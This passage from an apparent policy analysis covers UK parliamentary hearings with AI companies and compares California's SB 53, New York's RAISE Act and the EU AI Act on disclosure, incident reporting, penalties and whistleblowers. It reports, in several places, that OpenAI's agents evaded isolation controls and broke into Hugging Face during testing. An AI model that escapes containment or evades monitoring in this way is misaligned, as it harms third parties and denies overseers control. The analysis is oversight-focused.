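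Byrne's committee asked for the full version on 27 November. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. In the letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this "a trade-off". White also described METR's access without saying whether it was permanent.

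Byrne replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish something, but does not rule out showing it to a committee in private. This seems right, since rivals would learn nothing from a confidential copy unless somebody leaked it, and White had not mentioned leaks. If Anthropic refuses again, the committee will be in roughly the position its predecessors were in with Facebook, because the company and presumably the documents are in the United States.

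### The hearing of 13 October

On 22 September the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published letters to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta about a hearing on AI security three weeks later. The committee used the word "inviting" in its announcement, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). Koopman's report for City AM, *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow* (2026), used "summoned" in its headline, and LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* used "summoned" and "invited" in consecutive paragraphs. The difference matters because a company can turn down an invitation, and Google and OpenAI had turned down an earlier session in 2025.

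This time all four companies sent someone. Refusing would have looked bad so soon after the Hugging Face break-in and a highly publicised resignation from Anthropic. But only one of the four people Byrne had written to, Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI, appeared. Google DeepMind sent Owen Larter, who works on public policy, instead of Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior vice president who helps lead its research. Anthropic sent Lord Booth-Smith, its head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and Meta sent Rob Sherman, another policy executive. The committee had little ground to complain, because it had asked only for "an appropriate representative". But MPs with questions about how engineers decide a model is safe had to put them to people whose job is to talk to governments.

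The letters contained ten questions, which the companies were to answer in writing before the hearing. Among other things, the committee asked:

- whether the law should require safety testing before release, or whether developers should keep deciding which of their models need it;
- whether AISI should have access to models and training data;
- whether the executives who approve a release should be personally liable for it;
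- what would make a company halt development of a powerful model;
- whether companies would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents, including deception by a model and signs that human control was failing.

The MPs heard from former employees first, then put their evidence straight to the companies, and heard from AISI and senior officials on a final panel. That order was sensible because it is harder for an executive to ignore a former employee's testimony an hour later in the same room than to ignore a magazine article.

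Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI because he had stopped believing it would behave responsibly, told the committee that risk tolerance across the industry was "catastrophically high". He said he had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public and that the company had blocked publication of some internal research and forecasts. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, described resistance inside the company to calling the technology dangerous. Koopman (2026) reports both accounts in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*.

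Adler had left in late 2024 and acknowledged the culture might have changed since. This limits his evidence, as does the fact that people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff. But David Robinson's essay ten days earlier had described a similar culture at OpenAI in 2026, and Kokotajlo's claim about unpublished research is specific enough for a committee to pursue. MPs could ask OpenAI which papers it had held back and who had made those decisions.

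### What the companies and officials said

Booth-Smith told MPs that rules for AI companies should be mandatory and that voluntary commitments were not enough. Duff Gordon wanted some mandatory elements, beginning with incident reporting, and did not think relying on voluntary commitments was a good long-term plan. When the committee asked Larter directly whether Google DeepMind supported a binding legal framework, he replied that the company's priority was to work on standards. Sherman observed that Britain already had regulators for particular sectors and so was not starting from scratch. These details come from the Argentine news site Infobae, which published one of the fullest accounts of the session.

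Byrne told *Wired* that he had wanted the hearing to expose these differences and to show that nobody could rely on self-regulation. That aim made him, as chair, a less than ideal examiner, but his question was fair, and Google DeepMind and Meta could have undermined his point by answering yes.

The MPs also asked what would happen if the security services or AISI warned that a model was dangerous. Duff Gordon said OpenAI would treat the warning as a top priority and could stop training or deploying the model if the company controlled it. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if one of these agencies presented convincing evidence. According to *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, a report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, both added that other companies sometimes run the models on their own infrastructure, and the developer cannot always switch those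 copies off.

This was a better answer than Parliament got in November 2023, when a Lords committee asked Sherman and Larter, who was then at Microsoft, whether their companies could recall an unsafe model. Sherman talked about Meta's responsible use guide and Larter did not reply, though the committee was short of time (PC Gamer's *Microsoft and Meta bosses were asked outright by a UK government committee*). Three years later, two other companies at least told MPs when they could and could not stop a model, but each company still decides whether the evidence is convincing.

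Duff Gordon cited the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra as evidence that OpenAI does stop. He said the model "didn't refuse enough" and that the decision to cancel it showed the company was "not racing to the bottom" (LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*).

The officials were blunter than the executives. De Zoete explained that AISI does not certify, approve or reject models, and cannot stop a company from releasing one that AISI considers dangerous. Cat Little, the most senior civil servant in the Cabinet Office, which is responsible for AISI, confirmed to an MP that the whole regime was voluntary for the moment.

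A committee of MPs and peers had already reported in September that AISI had no statutory powers and that no regulator could test models before release or block them, as ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* describes, but Little's confirmation means MPs can now quote the official in charge. Ministers had been much vaguer. After the Hugging Face incident, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs another select committee, asked Narayan in writing whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). Byrne also wrote to Narayan about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" and enclosed an article he had written for *The Times*.

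### Sworn testimony in New York

Eight days before the London hearing, the New York City Council had questioned the same four companies under oath. Its speaker, Julie Menin, asked each of them to promise not to release a model that failed an internal test or a test by outsiders the company had not picked. The table compares their replies, as the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported them, with what they told MPs.

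| Company | New York: will you hold back a model that fails a test? | London: should rules be binding? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It will not release models it does not consider safe, and has delayed launches before | Some should, starting with incident reporting |
| Anthropic | Independent evaluation is important, but measuring risk is intricate | Yes |
| Google | Predicting catastrophic risk is "not a perfect science" (translated) | Its priority is standards |
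| Meta | It has several layers of safety, and did not want to be imprecise about risk | Britain already has sector regulators |

None of these replies is the promise Menin asked for. OpenAI's comes closest, but it relies on the company's own opinion instead of an outsider's test. An oath makes false statements punishable, but it made little difference here because it is hard to show that a statement about what a company considers safe is false. An oath is more useful for questions about the past, such as whether a model failed a test before its release and who knew.

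The hearing did bring out one important disagreement. Logan Graham of Anthropic said that the company publishes estimates of how likely certain threats are. Alice Friend of Google said the science was not yet rigorous enough to give precise probabilities for some catastrophic risks. These positions are compatible if Anthropic's estimates are rough, but readers of those estimates should know that an expert at a competitor doubts some of these risks can yet be calculated precisely.

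In August, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI to ask how it monitors agents during tests and whether the agents had evaded its controls, and 22 wrote to Anthropic about its safety protocols (The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026)). Their party was in the minority and could not issue subpoenas by itself, so the companies could reply as they chose.

### How to judge an answer

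*Who Can Say No?* contains a useful test for replies like these. Rosenbacke and colleagues want answers of "the kind a communications team can't write", and they think each one needs four things:

1. The name of a person with the authority to make the decision, whom others can question about it afterwards.
2. The date on which the arrangement began or will begin.
3. A number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a colleague challenged them.
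4. A stop that the company has used, or has tested while independent observers watched. Failing that, the company should admit that it has done neither.

By this standard, OpenAI's answer about GPT-6.1 Astra does fairly well, because the company did stop and the date is public. But Duff Gordon's explanation, as LBC reported it, included no figure for how often the model should have refused, and no outsider watched the decision. The offers to withdraw a model after a warning from MI5 or AISI do much worse, since they came with no name, date or number and nobody has tested them. De Zoete's answer was probably the best of the day, because he openly said that AISI has no power to stop anything.

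The test is too strict in places. Friend's statement about probabilities would fail it for giving no number, though the missing number was the informative part. Naming people is also risky, since a company could blame one manager for a decision that a dozen people made. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose decision records that would reduce this risk by also covering the people who supplied the evidence. Only a supervisor would see the names of those who objected. The researchers accept that such a record does not provide accountability unless somebody can act on it.

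The October hearings added a moderate amount to what the companies had already published. OpenAI's support for binding rules was not new, since it had called for mandatory safety requirements and independent assessment the previous month (TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*). Google DeepMind's and Meta's reluctance to support such rules was more revealing, as was the admission that developers cannot always switch off their own models, because companies have little reason to publish either. The hearings apparently produced no documents or test results, and did not identify anyone who had approved a risky release.

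A second hearing would also give MPs a chance to ask what Anthropic means by mandatory rules. Within days of Booth-Smith's evidence, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Washington became public. Under the draft, the US government could halt a model's training only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent risk and that nothing less restrictive would work, and the order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also have stopped American states from requiring safety plans or incident reports (Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*). Anthropic has said it will rewrite the wording on state laws. Booth-Smith's answer was consistent with this bill, so MPs have reason to ask what binding rules would let a government do, as well as whether rules should be binding.

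The committee can at least ask again. The day after the hearing, it turned the hearing into a long-term inquiry and said it would track commitments and "revisit unanswered questions" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)). Its exchange with Anthropic over the METR report is an early example.

### The case for standards and cooperation

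Larter's preference for standards is more than evasion, because a law that requires a model to be acceptably safe needs an agreed way of measuring safety. Rough (2026) explains in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, that experts still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. If Parliament wrote today's tests into law, developers might have to keep passing them long after the tests had stopped measuring anything important. Companies that work with AISI on new tests can replace a bad one in weeks.

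The companies also have a decent argument against separate national rules. Sherman told MPs and peers in February that Meta does not build separate models for different countries, and Ginny Badanes of Microsoft worried that a patchwork of national approaches might fail to address shared risks (Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*). Large developers could probably cope with a patchwork better than small ones, since they can afford the lawyers and the testing. Several British regulators had told the same inquiry that they lacked resources more than powers, so a new statute without more funding would not help them much.

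AISI's record is probably the best evidence for cooperation. It has tested dozens of models without any legal powers, and Narayan regained its access in October by lobbying the White House. If British law had required Anthropic to hand over Mythos 5.1 while the White House was asking it not to, the company would have had to defy one government or keep the model out of Britain.

But voluntary cooperation produces the least information about the companies that outsiders most need to examine. The companies that share their models tend to be those with good results to show, and the 2024 report suggests that others did not share theirs. Standards also provide no remedy when a company fails to meet them. Larter, Sherman and Badanes made a good case for getting international standards right, but they did not explain why a developer should be free to ignore those standards once they exist.

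### Guardrails for Growth

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The report praised AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise but pointed out that AISI "is not a regulator". The MPs wrote that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that AISI sees a model before release, that companies disclose incidents, or that anyone acts when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

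The committee listed ten weaknesses in the British arrangements. The table pairs each with an example, though it did not choose all the examples.

| Weakness | Example |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harm or risk | Companies set different safety thresholds and judge whether they meet them |
| No legal power to get access to models | AISI could not test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release |
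| No independent verification of safety claims | Outside evaluators see what the developer agrees to show them |
| Weak controls on training, testing and internal use | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test |
| No compulsory safety evidence before release | xAI released Grok 3 without technical documentation |
| No compulsory incident reporting | OpenAI chose not to disclose its agents' use of a German wiki |
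| No power to restrict or halt a model | AISI cannot block a model it thinks dangerous |
| Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Developers cannot recall a model once people have copied its weights |
| Poor liability and redress | Developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their models |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Contracts and money discourage staff from raising concerns |

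The point about liability comes from *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), a report by the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights.

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator separate from AISI. According to a summary by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause dangerous training and testing, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks the developer cannot control. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, because they answer to Parliament, and AISI would supply the technical evidence. A significant change to a model would trigger a new assessment.

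Keeping AISI separate from the regulator is a good idea because developers might share an unfinished model with a body that cannot punish them but hide it from one that can. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, collects pilots' reports of their own mistakes for the same reason. The separation would not be complete, since AISI's findings would inform the regulator's decisions, and Parliament would have to determine what AISI could pass on.

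The two bodies would also compete with AI companies, and with each other, for a small number of experts. Onwurah raised a related problem in her letter to Narayan. Matt Clifford, a former adviser on AI to the Prime Minister, had taken a global lobbying job with Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. She called this a clear conflict of interest. A regulator that hires from the companies it regulates, and loses staff to them, would need stricter rules on conflicts of interest than ARIA appears to have had.

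A bigger obstacle is that American and Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction develop most of the leading models, as the committee acknowledged. A British regulator could keep a model off the British market, which matters to companies that want British customers. It could not easily pause training or testing in California, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. The MPs called for an international convention on AI safety and want ministers to publish negotiating objectives within three months. They also said that seeking an agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

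The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told another committee at the end of November that humans must always keep control of AI systems and that Britain would seek an international agreement through its G20 presidency. Meanwhile, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

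## Laws that attach penalties to disclosure

Britain still relies on voluntary disclosure, but California and the European Union now penalise AI developers that withhold or misreport safety information, and New York will do so from January 2027. The three laws require fairly similar documents. They differ more in whether officials can question developers about their filings or stop a model that looks dangerous.

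### California's SB 53

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger predecessor to SB 53 and asked for the expert review that became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) described SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach". The state enacted the bill in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

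The law applies to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The text, as copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these large developers to do the following:

- Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. It must cover ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, the use of outside evaluators and the risks of using models inside the company. If a developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.
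- Publish a report by the day each new model comes out, summarising the tests for catastrophic risk, the results and how far outsiders took part. A system card can serve as this report.
- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.
- Report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
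- Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about how well it follows its framework.

A developer that breaks one of these rules, or fails to follow its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty clause covers only large developers, so a start-up that trained a frontier model and lied about its risks would break SB 53 without facing a fine under it.

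The law forbids developers from ignoring their own frameworks, so a court can punish a developer for its conduct as well as for hiding information, even though the developer wrote the standard. The law does not specify how strict a framework must be. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, so a compliant report could include the 98 per cent refusal rate from the earlier example without anyone outside the company having checked it.

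The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of the four categories require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

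As far as anyone knows, the break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody and did much less than $1 billion of damage, so OpenAI would have had to report it under SB 53 only if it met the test for deception. Whether it did is arguable. The agents evaded the controls meant to isolate them, but OpenAI could say that they did not deceive its staff, or that the risk of a catastrophe had not materially risen. A company could lose control of its agents dozens of times and still have to send the state very few reports. This is because some categories were narrowed to incidents "that actually result in harm", which the committee's analysis lists among the changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents.

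The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no power to question the developer, inspect its records or test its models. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office will publish an annual summary that leaves out the companies' names. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish if they describe and justify the redactions. They must keep the unredacted text for five years, which could help an investigator who later subpoenas it.

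### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it. In an accompanying memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

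New York's amended RAISE Act borrows most of California's definitions and duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. But the two laws define an incident the same way, so the shorter deadline applies to the same few events.

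New York added a filing requirement that California lacks. Under the bill text published by the New York State Senate, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement must name the company's main owners and three people who will answer government inquiries, and it must contain "all the information required by the office". The office can also write rules.

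That phrase could matter a good deal. The office could add a question about who approves the release of a model, which Aaronson and Moreno could not find out from four companies' websites, and a developer that left it blank might not have a valid statement. But the statement needs renewing only every two years, or when ownership or the reported information changes, and a company can fill in the form with carefully drafted sentences. The ban on operating without a statement also does not include a safety requirement, so a developer with a dangerous model and complete paperwork could keep operating.

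### Could Washington override the states?

Federal law can override state law, and SB 53 does not apply where that happens. Both states would also let developers meet their incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that state officials accept as at least as strict. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute.

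A comprehensive AI bill was still pending in Congress in mid-November 2026, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. A separate draft that Anthropic had circulated would have overridden state laws like these two, though the company has promised to rewrite that part. A federal law with stronger powers would be a fair exchange for the state laws, but one that removed the duties they impose and put little in their place would again leave companies to choose much of what they disclose in the United States.

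### The European Union's AI Act

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

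Most of the information that the EU AI Act requires from developers goes to officials rather than the public. Developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, but they have to hand over technical documentation only when the AI Office asks for it. The public may therefore learn less about a model's dangers from the Act than from California's SB 53, although the AI Office can learn much more than California officials can.

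A voluntary code of practice fills in the details, and a company that follows it can use it to show that it is complying with the Act. Signatories agree to send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model, normally before launch. They also accept deadlines for a first report on an incident once they know that their model was involved:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
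- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment

Unlike the American laws, the code covers a break-in that hurts nobody.

The Commission can demand documents from a developer, and it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, including through access to the source code. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, and it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, refusing access, or giving an incomplete or misleading answer.

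The table sets the three laws against the stages in Bovens's definition of accountability.

| Stage | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Informing the public | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | The same | Summary of training content |
| Informing officials | Incidents in 15 days, internal risks every three months | Incidents in 72 hours, internal risks every three months, disclosure statement every two years | Documentation on request, serious incidents in 2 to 15 days under the code |
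| Questioning | No power in the law itself | Office sets the contents of the disclosure statement | Commission can demand documents and test models |
| Judgement | A court, if the attorney general sues | The same | Commission, with appeal to the EU's courts |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |
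| Stopping a model | None | Only for a missing disclosure statement | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it in Europe |

California requires developers to publish but creates no matching power to question or stop them, although its attorney general can use general powers of investigation, and did so with OpenAI in the autumn. EU law provides for all three, but the EU can control a model only within the European market. It had held these powers for only four months by early December, so there is hardly any record of how it uses them.

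### The first test of SB 53

A dispute about the California law began within weeks of its taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's *Preparedness Framework*. The framework called for special safeguards designed to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

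The Midas Project, a non-profit that logs changes to AI companies' policies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had included this interpretation in the safety report published with the model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports both sides.

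The argument then moved to whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it did not, based on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks independently, and argued that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

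If the case had gone to court, the outcome would probably have depended on how a judge read one passage of the framework. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, so OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading could well protect its public claims to have complied. But the separate duty to follow the framework has no such exception, so a company that breaks its own rules because it misread them in good faith has still violated that duty.

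If OpenAI's clarification was a material change to the framework, the company had 30 days to publish a modified version with a justification, but it owed nothing further if the clarification only explained what the framework had always meant. A developer naturally prefers the second description, and the law assigns no official to decide which is correct before the model goes on sale.

A representative of California's attorney general told Nolan that the department was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including the new ones on AI, but would not confirm or deny any investigation. The state sued OpenAI nine months later, but over different conduct and under much older laws. The Midas Project could not take the matter further itself, because only the attorney general can seek the penalty.

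The penalty would also have been small. Nolan writes that it could have reached millions of dollars in total, depending on how serious the violations were and how long they lasted. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little, in effect only that a company choose a plan and be honest about it. That is a reasonable complaint, but SB 53 still turned what would have been an argument about whether OpenAI had kept a promise into one about whether it had broken the law. OpenAI had to defend its conduct as lawful, and it did so publicly within days.

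### When a safety claim becomes a legal claim

American states also have general laws against deceptive business practices, which apply to AI companies. These laws make a company liable for misleading people with what it publishes, including voluntary disclosures, but do not require it to publish anything.

Florida was the first to use its version, on 1 June 2026, when its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman personally. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, including deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, defective design, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state alleges that ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, helped mass shooters and collected data from children without their parents' consent.

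Under Florida law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. The state first cites OpenAI's publicity, including its statements that safety is "core to our mission" and that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". It alleges that the company knew the product often gave false or dangerous answers and did not warn people. It also alleges that OpenAI misrepresented the adequacy of its safety testing, and that Altman personally pushed an earlier model, GPT-4o, to release without sufficient review.

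A court can impose up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, which in Florida includes cases where the company should have known better. Florida also seeks damages and orders barring OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and from collecting young children's data without parental consent. Unusually, the complaint also names Altman, alleging that he chose which features went into production. If that claim succeeds, an executive would be held responsible for a release decision, whereas system cards don't normally say who made such decisions. Florida had also opened a separate criminal investigation of OpenAI in April, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

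California's suit of 16 November concerns people who may never have used an OpenAI product. It brings one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and another for public nuisance. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing after signs that agents had escaped.

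The nuisance claim does not require that anyone believed those assurances. Hugging Face, for example, was a victim of the break-in whether or not it had read a system card. A public nuisance affects a community or a considerable number of people, and the state argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. The claim addresses the weakness of relying on customers, who have little reason to punish a developer for harm to strangers.

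Neither claim relies on the penalty in SB 53. The state has not explained this choice, but the older laws allow more than the fine SB 53 provides for. Under the claims it brought, California can ask a judge to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models and to make the company give up any profits it made through misconduct. The older laws also do not require a death.

The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, IBTimes UK reports. The two named defendants are OpenAI's foundation and its main company. The total depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. It would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents, and $500 million if it counted 100,000 people who had each received a misleading assurance.

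*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, from CBS News, reports OpenAI's defence that the suit singles it out over a problem common to every major lab. This defence answers the nuisance claim better than the claim about misleading statements. If no developer knows how to contain its agents reliably, OpenAI can argue that its testing was no worse than the industry's. But a company that tells people its tests are under control is responsible for whether that is true, whatever its competitors do.

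No court had ruled on the California allegations by the time of those reports. At least eight states were also suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to the Associated Press. The company said it had built in protections for children and would keep improving them. These cases could take years. They are also a limited way to find out what a developer should have disclosed, because a judge rules on one company's past conduct and does not write a reporting standard for others.

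Consumer law is also harder to apply to vague claims. A court can check a claim that agents cannot reach the internet against the evidence, but it would have trouble establishing that safety is not "core" to a company's mission. Developers' lawyers know this, and the claims easiest to defend in court tend to be the least useful to readers.

### Brussels and the research exemption

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents may be the first serious test of the Commission's new powers. By mid-October 2026 the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

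Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover the break-ins. The Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before the developer puts it on the market, and the agents were being tested when they broke out. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since a law that regulated every experiment would burden university laboratories as well as companies.

There are decent arguments against applying the exclusion. CBS News reported that only one of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in had not been released to the public, so the exclusion may not protect OpenAI's work on the other, depending on when and where it went on sale. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could reply that it meant to run a closed test and that the agents entered the real world without permission. That may be a correct reading of the Act, which defines real-world testing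 as something a developer sets out to do. But the result would be awkward, because the companies with the weakest containment would benefit from a rule written for laboratories.

If the lawyers are right, the EU can question a developer closely about a model it sells but has much less power over the stage before sale, when the worst known incidents happened. SB 53 is better in this one respect, because it requires summaries of the risks from internal use and exempts models that are not on sale only through its narrow definition of an incident.

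### Protection for staff who speak up

Most of these laws depend on somebody inside the company noticing a breach. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts or policies to stop certain employees from reporting a danger, and from retaliating against those who do. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or colleagues with the power to investigate.

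Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who used it and quarterly reports to the company's directors and officers, except any executive the employee has accused. If an employee shows in court that reporting contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. This is a strong provision because employees can rarely prove what their managers were thinking.

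SB 53's whistleblower protections are limited to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. OpenAI's on-call responders in June would probably count, but an engineer who saw the problem while working on a product might not. That engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report a violation of the law but not those who report a danger that breaks no law. Legislators also removed contractors from the SB 53 protections, although outside contractors may do some of the testing.

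Reports to the press are not on SB 53's list either. David Robinson's essay in *The Atlantic* told readers more about OpenAI's culture than any official report had, but an employee who published something similar while still at the company could not rely on this section. There is a case for leaving out the press, because the attorney general, unlike a newspaper, can protect information about a weapon. That case would be stronger if the public could learn what happens to reports made to the attorney general, but they are exempt from the public records law, and from 2027 the attorney general will publish only anonymised, aggregate information about them each year.

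New York's amended act has no section on whistleblowers. The EU's AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive, which is broader than California's law in some ways. The directive covers contractors and former workers, and it protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when officials have failed to act on a report. But it protects people through the national laws of EU countries, and most of the staff who build frontier models work elsewhere.

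### Are the fines big enough?

A penalty of $1 million is about a millionth of the $850 billion valuation that Florida's complaint gives for OpenAI. It is also far too small to deter the developer in the earlier example, which gained $20 million by hiding a bad test result. Even if California were certain to catch it, a single fine would leave the developer $19 million better off. The state would have to prove 20 separate violations to remove the gain. New York, which has a higher penalty for repeat offences, would have to prove eight.

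The European fine rises with a company's turnover. For a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, a 3 per cent fine is $600 million, which would deter the same concealment even if the chance of detection were only about 4 per cent.

Supporters of the American laws can point out that a finding that a company lied to a state about catastrophic risk would do more than lead to a fine. It would also worry the company's customers, embarrass its executives and help other plaintiffs. The investors who sold shares in dangerous mines seem to have reacted to information at least as much as to fines. These effects are real but hard to predict, and they would occur only after somebody had discovered the concealment. Restoring the $10 million cap that California's bill once contained would still leave the maximum fine modest for companies of this size.

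### Will companies promise less?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to make fewer. This is fairly easy under SB 53, because a developer must address ten topics but can cover each in general language, and can later loosen a commitment by publishing the change with a justification.

If OpenAI responded to the Midas Project by rewriting its framework so that high cyber risk required the extra safeguards only in combination with long-range autonomy, it could comply fully by publishing the new text and a paragraph explaining the change. The law would have worked as its drafters intended, but the next model like GPT-5.3-Codex would have less protection than critics thought the framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex itself.

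Zhu's study of silent revisions found that companies were already weakening their frameworks, so the law cannot be the only cause. The law also makes the weakening somewhat more visible, because companies must now justify their changes. Nobody has yet shown whether legal liability has sped up the weakening, and its effect would be difficult to separate from developers' ordinary reasons for rewriting a rule.

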